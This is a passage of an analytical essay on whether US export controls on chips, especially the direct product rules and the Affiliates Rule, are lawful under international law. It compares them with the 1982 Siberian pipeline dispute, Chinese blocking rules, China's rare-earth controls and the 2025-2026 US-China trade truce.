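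The direct product rules can apply to goods with no American parts. Dodge finds that none of the six grounds for jurisdiction fits them. The list of grounds is not closed, so another genuine connection could suffice, but it is unclear whether the origin of a technology counts as one. The effects ground helps little because the effects have to be substantial. When a Taiwanese company sells a phone chip in Shenzhen, any effect in the United States would come later, through whatever the buyer built with it.

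Voetelink thinks that security can justify the rules in principle, and he relies on the protective ground. He and Dodge disagree largely about how much that ground covers. A processor for a supercomputer that models hypersonic weapons is a plausible threat to American security, but it is not obvious that a basic radio chip for a Huawei phone is one, and footnote 1 covers such chips. The rules limited to particular goods, such as AI chips, are therefore easier to defend than footnotes 1 and 4, which cover any item that meets the technology test.

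Nationality jurisdiction lets a state regulate its own companies, so it does not support the headquarters test, which singles out companies from other countries. The test also applies only to items already subject to the EAR, so BIS needs a separate basis for jurisdiction over the chip. For example, a Taiwanese server maker might sell AI servers to the Malaysian subsidiary of an unlisted Chinese retailer. The United States can argue that the Chinese parent might use the computing power for military work, but BIS has made no finding that this retailer would. Regulating this sale is one of the hardest uses of these rules to justify under the protective ground.

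No court is likely to settle the dispute. China complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the American chip controls in December 2022, but the WTO's appeals body has no judges, so the losing side can block a ruling by appealing. The International Court of Justice cannot hear a general complaint against the United States without American consent.

### The Siberian pipeline

The United States also tried to restrict foreign companies' exports in 1982. The Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, and European companies had contracts to supply equipment for it. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology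 under licence. One was Alsthom-Atlantique, a French company that made turbine rotors to General Electric's designs.

In legal comments sent to Washington in August, the European Community argued that a subsidiary incorporated in France is a French company whoever owns it, and that goods and technology do not carry a nationality abroad. It also denied that the sales had any direct and substantial effect in the United States. France and Britain ordered companies to carry out their contracts, and Washington cut some of those companies off from American goods.

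In September the dispute reached a Dutch court in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles v. Sensor Nederland*. Sensor, a Dutch company with an American owner, had agreed to supply a French buyer with 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments used to survey for oil and gas, for delivery to the Soviet Union. It then refused to deliver them because of the American ban, and the buyer sued.

The District Court in The Hague considered the same grounds that Dodge lists. Sensor was Dutch, so nationality gave the United States no authority over it. The protective ground did not apply either, because Reagan's purpose was to show displeasure at events in Poland. The court also could not see how a non-American company's export of non-American goods to the Soviet Union would have direct and unlawful effects inside the United States. It ordered Sensor to deliver the geophones.

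Reagan lifted the ban in November 1982 and said the allies had reached an understanding on trade with the Soviet Union.

The part of Reagan's ban that covered foreign licensees resembles today's direct product rules, so the precedent helps critics of those rules. But the Dutch court in *Sensor* rejected the protective principle as a basis for the ban because of Reagan's aims. BIS says its chip controls are meant to keep military capability from a rival. A court that followed *Sensor* could accept the protective principle as a basis for controls on AI chips but reject it for controls on ordinary phone parts.

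### The argument from consent

The United States has also argued that companies accept conditions when they buy its technology. They often sign agreements to follow US export rules, as recipients normally did under the original direct product rule, and they can buy elsewhere if they dislike the terms.

A related argument is that nobody has a right to American goods. Dodge cites two legal scholars, Tom Ruys and Cedric Ryngaert, who argue that most US sanctions only deny foreigners access to American markets, banks or territory, and that international law does not guarantee that access.

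In 1982 the European Community argued that a private contract cannot give a government powers it would otherwise lack. The US can still fairly argue that a company consented to its rules if the company knew the terms and signed them. That argument is weak for a foundry that bought its American machines before footnote 1 existed. It is even weaker for a factory using a Chinese machine whose maker relied on American technology, because that factory may never have dealt with an American company.

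The argument about access also supports denial orders better than fines. When BIS issues a denial order against a foreign company, it is mostly refusing to let American goods go to that company, but to fine the company for a sale in Shanghai, BIS needs authority over the sale itself.

In *Export Controls on Advanced Technology* (*Academic Journal of Zhongzhou*, 2025), Peking University legal scholars Shi Ruowen and He Qisheng argue that American law in effect assigns a nationality to goods, and that this is particularly hard to reconcile with the need for a genuine connection. BIS used language that fits their description when it announced its data-centre rule in November 2026. It said it was protecting "sensitive American technology", although TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan.

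Shi and He advise listed Chinese companies to use the US removal procedure and to seek damages or injunctions in Chinese courts. They also want China to refine its rules of origin so that its export control law applies more widely. This recommendation is in some tension with their criticism of the United States, because rules of origin determine which goods still count as Chinese after they leave China. The journal received the article on 30 September 2025, nine days before Beijing announced controls on foreign products containing Chinese rare earths.

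### Why the chipmaking countries comply

America's allies protested loudly in 1982, but Dodge points out that Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have not protested against the current direct product rules and have supported controls on advanced chips for China. Customary international law depends on what states do and accept as law, so this lack of protest strengthens the American legal position.

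Each of these governments has practical reasons to keep quiet, so their silence does not show that they agree. Their companies depend on American tools and customers, some of the governments rely on the United States for defence, and they also get something in return.

| Government | What it does itself | What it or its companies obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Controls ASML's advanced machines | Exemption from most of the December 2024 equipment rules |
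| Japan | Has controlled advanced chipmaking machines since July 2023 | The same exemption |
| South Korea | Controls strategic goods, but has no exemption from the equipment rules | A presumption of approval for high-bandwidth memory sent to Korean-owned plants in China; places on BIS's list of trusted packagers |
| Taiwan | Added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025 | Easier treatment for chip designers with headquarters in Taiwan |

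The Netherlands and Japan have the better arrangement because they decide for themselves which chipmaking machines may go to China. South Korea has more to lose from a dispute with the United States because Samsung and SK Hynix run memory plants in China that use American equipment, and BIS can decide whether new tools and parts reach them.

This arrangement depends on Washington leaving allied governments some choice. In 2026 a Dutch minister went to Washington to try to stop a proposed ban affecting ASML. The strict form of the MATCH Act would remove much of the Netherlands' choice if it became law. A dispute over that would be much more like the 1982 pipeline dispute, in which some suppliers ignored the American order, but ASML could not simply do the same because it needs American parts.

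### China's lists and blocking rules

China created its unreliable entity list in 2020, the year after BIS listed Huawei. Its penalties go further than those of the US Entity List. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026), the 11 American entities that Beijing added in April 2025 could not import from China, export to it or make new investments there.

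China's separate export control list is a closer match to the US Entity List. In April 2025, China added 16 American entities to it and barred exports of dual-use goods to them, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). It later suspended those measures as part of the truce with Washington.

Despite the truce, China added ten more American companies to its export control list in June 2026, when BIS had added nobody to the Entity List for eight months. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) reports that China was responding to the Pentagon's naming of more Chinese military companies. The ten included the defence supplier Oshkosh Defense, as well as MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to build an American supply of rare earths. The order also barred anyone in any country from passing Chinese dual-use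 goods to the ten, so it covers reexports, as an Entity List entry does.

In August, Beijing prohibited six other American entities from dealing with people and organisations in China, accusing them of supporting sanctions over Xinjiang. It also tightened controls on drone exports to the United States. The Commerce Ministry said the measures were prompted by new restrictions on Chinese companies, especially those imposed by the US Federal Communications Commission, and called its response "overall restrained", according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026).

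#### Rules against obeying foreign law

Other Chinese measures target companies that comply with foreign restrictions. Blocking rules from January 2021 let the Commerce Ministry forbid compliance with a foreign law it considers unjustified. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed that June, lets a Chinese company sue someone who carries out discriminatory foreign measures against it.

The State Council went further in April 2026 with rules that bar anyone from enforcing, or helping to enforce, foreign measures that amount to "unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026). The Russian journalist Makarychev writes in *Как Китай расширяет комплекс мер по противодействию западным санкциям* (2026) that foreign companies that break the rules risk fines, cancelled visas, frozen assets and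 limits on investment and trade.

A Korean toolmaker with a service centre in Wuxi might cancel a Chinese factory's order because footnote 5 requires a US licence. If Beijing applied its rules to the case, the factory could sue the toolmaker in China, and officials could punish the toolmaker for obeying BIS. If the toolmaker delivered the machine without the licence, BIS could fine it or cut it off from American parts. The threat from China is more serious for a company with staff and property there than for one that only ships from abroad.

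China first used the 2026 rules against the European Union. In May it applied them to an EU investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. In August it barred compliance with parts of an EU investigation into the online retailer JD.com, which was trying to buy the German company Ceconomy. The Justice Ministry objected that the EU had demanded large amounts of information located in China, as Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026) reports.

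China has good reason to be careful about using the rules against chip suppliers. Fining the Korean toolmaker for cancelling would not give the Chinese factory a machine, and it might persuade other foreign suppliers to close their Chinese offices. The threat is more useful in cases like JD.com's, where China controls the information the foreign authority wants.

### The rare-earth controls of October 2025

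Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and many electronic products. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven of the metals. On 9 October, ten days after BIS released the Affiliates Rule, China announced much broader controls.

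The Commerce Ministry's Announcement No. 61 extended China's rare-earth export controls to goods made outside China. A listed foreign-made product would need a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare-earth materials made up at least 0.1 percent of its value. Certain rare-earth products made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling would also need one. The first requirement resembles the American de minimis rule, and the second a direct product rule.

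| | United States | China's October 2025 design |
|---|---|---|
| Content threshold | Usually 25 percent, 10 percent for a few countries, zero for some goods | 0.1 percent |
| Content that counts | US parts, software and technology that would need a licence for the destination | Listed rare-earth materials from China |
| Production test | US technology or software, or essential equipment based on it | Chinese rare-earth technology |
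| Foreign-made goods covered | From particular chips to any item, depending on the rule | Listed rare-earth products |
| Destinations | Vary by rule; worldwide for AI chips | Anywhere outside China |
| Owners | Companies at least 50 percent owned by listed parties, adding their stakes together (suspended) | Subsidiaries at least 50 percent owned by a party on China's control lists |
| Advanced chips | Presumption of denial for many sales to China | Case-by-case review for uses including logic chips at 14 nanometres or below |

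For a $10,000 product covered by both systems, the ordinary American threshold for China would be more than $2,500 of controlled content, while the Chinese threshold would be $10. The low Chinese threshold makes some sense for rare earths, because a few grams in a magnet can be essential to an expensive motor.

The American rules are broader in other respects. China's production test covered goods made with its rare-earth technology, but not everything made on a machine built with Chinese technology. China also limited its rule to rare-earth products, whereas footnotes 1 and 4 can cover any kind of item. A Chinese rule as broad as footnote 1 might let Beijing block sales of ordinary goods to an American defence company because a factory made them with Chinese equipment.

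China's rule raises the same legal problem. A Japanese company that makes magnets with Chinese dysprosium and sells them in Texas has no more obvious connection to Beijing than a Taiwanese foundry has to Washington. Beijing could argue that the material came from its territory, or that it needed the rule to protect its security. If the United States rejected those arguments, it would have trouble defending its own rules.

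China suspended its controls on foreign-made goods three weeks before they were due to take effect on 1 December 2025, so it never had to show that it could enforce them. Customs officers would have struggled to trace inputs worth 0.1 percent of a product's value through several factories. China would have had to rely on companies to check their suppliers, as BIS does.

### The bargain and its extensions

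Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. That day the United States announced it would pause the Affiliates Rule for a year. China agreed to suspend its October controls for the same period, according to *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, by Egan, Fisch and colleagues at the law firm Skadden. The wider truce also covered tariffs and farm purchases.

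Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension of the trade truce on 23 September 2026 after meeting the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. Bessent said they wanted to see whether they could make "a bigger deal", as ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports. Bessent also said China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans but falling short on other farm goods. BIS extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule in November, and China extended its own suspension on 9 November.

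The controls now have different expiry dates, and some were never part of the pause.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 controls on five more rare earths, related technology and foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's April 2025 licence requirement for seven rare earths | In force |
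| China's 2024 ban in principle on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's 2024 ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |

China still requires licences for dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers use in high-performance magnets for electric cars and missiles. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) could give the impression that both the April and October controls are on hold, because it describes them together before reporting that China paused "the measures", but Global Rift separates them. Beijing also kept its ban on sales to American military users when it extended the pause in export controls on gallium and the other metals, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

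The Shenzhen summit on 19 November 2026 did not produce a longer deal. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. The next day the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there was no agreement to continue past 10 January. *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (EconoTimes, 2026) quotes his view that China must first send more rare earths, and faster.

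### Should security rules be for sale?

Critics argue that a government cannot call a rule necessary for national security and then trade it for minerals. The way the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule supports their argument. Egan and colleagues point out that BIS suspended it for affiliates of all listed companies, not just Chinese ones. It is hard to see why a deal with Beijing required such a broad suspension. BIS could again treat a listed Russian company's subsidiary, for example, as an ordinary customer unless another control or Treasury sanctions applied.

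Suspending the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade deal also weakens the American legal case, which depends heavily on the claim of protecting national security. In 2019, a WTO panel ruling on a dispute between Russia and Ukraine held that governments can largely define their own essential security interests but must do so in good faith. It warned them against relabelling trade interests as security. A country challenging the Affiliates Rule could now cite the suspension as evidence that the rule serves trade interests. China would face the same objection to its rare-earth controls.

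But the United States also has a security interest in its supply of rare earths. American manufacturers need them for weapons as well as cars, and mines and refineries take years to build. Giving up a six-week-old rule to keep factories supplied is defensible.

The United States also kept its main chip controls throughout the truce. The direct product rules stayed in force, and BIS's data-centre rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. BIS listed Megaspeed four days later.

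The long halt in Entity List additions was more worrying, if officials held them back to protect the truce, because outsiders cannot easily judge what the United States got in return for listings it never published. China continued to add American companies to its own lists and kept the licence requirement for the rare earths that matter most for weapons. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought the United States had gained little from three summits in 2026.

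The first year of the exchange is easier to justify than extending it indefinitely. Each renewal gives American companies more time to find other suppliers, but also gives listed Chinese companies more time to set up subsidiaries. BIS could reduce the damage by restoring the rule for affiliates of listed companies outside China.

If neither government acts by 10 January, China's controls on foreign-made goods will take effect for the first time. A Japanese magnet maker could then need a Chinese licence to supply an American customer, and a Japanese instrument maker that uses enough controlled American parts could need a US licence to supply a subsidiary of a Chinese company on the Entity List.
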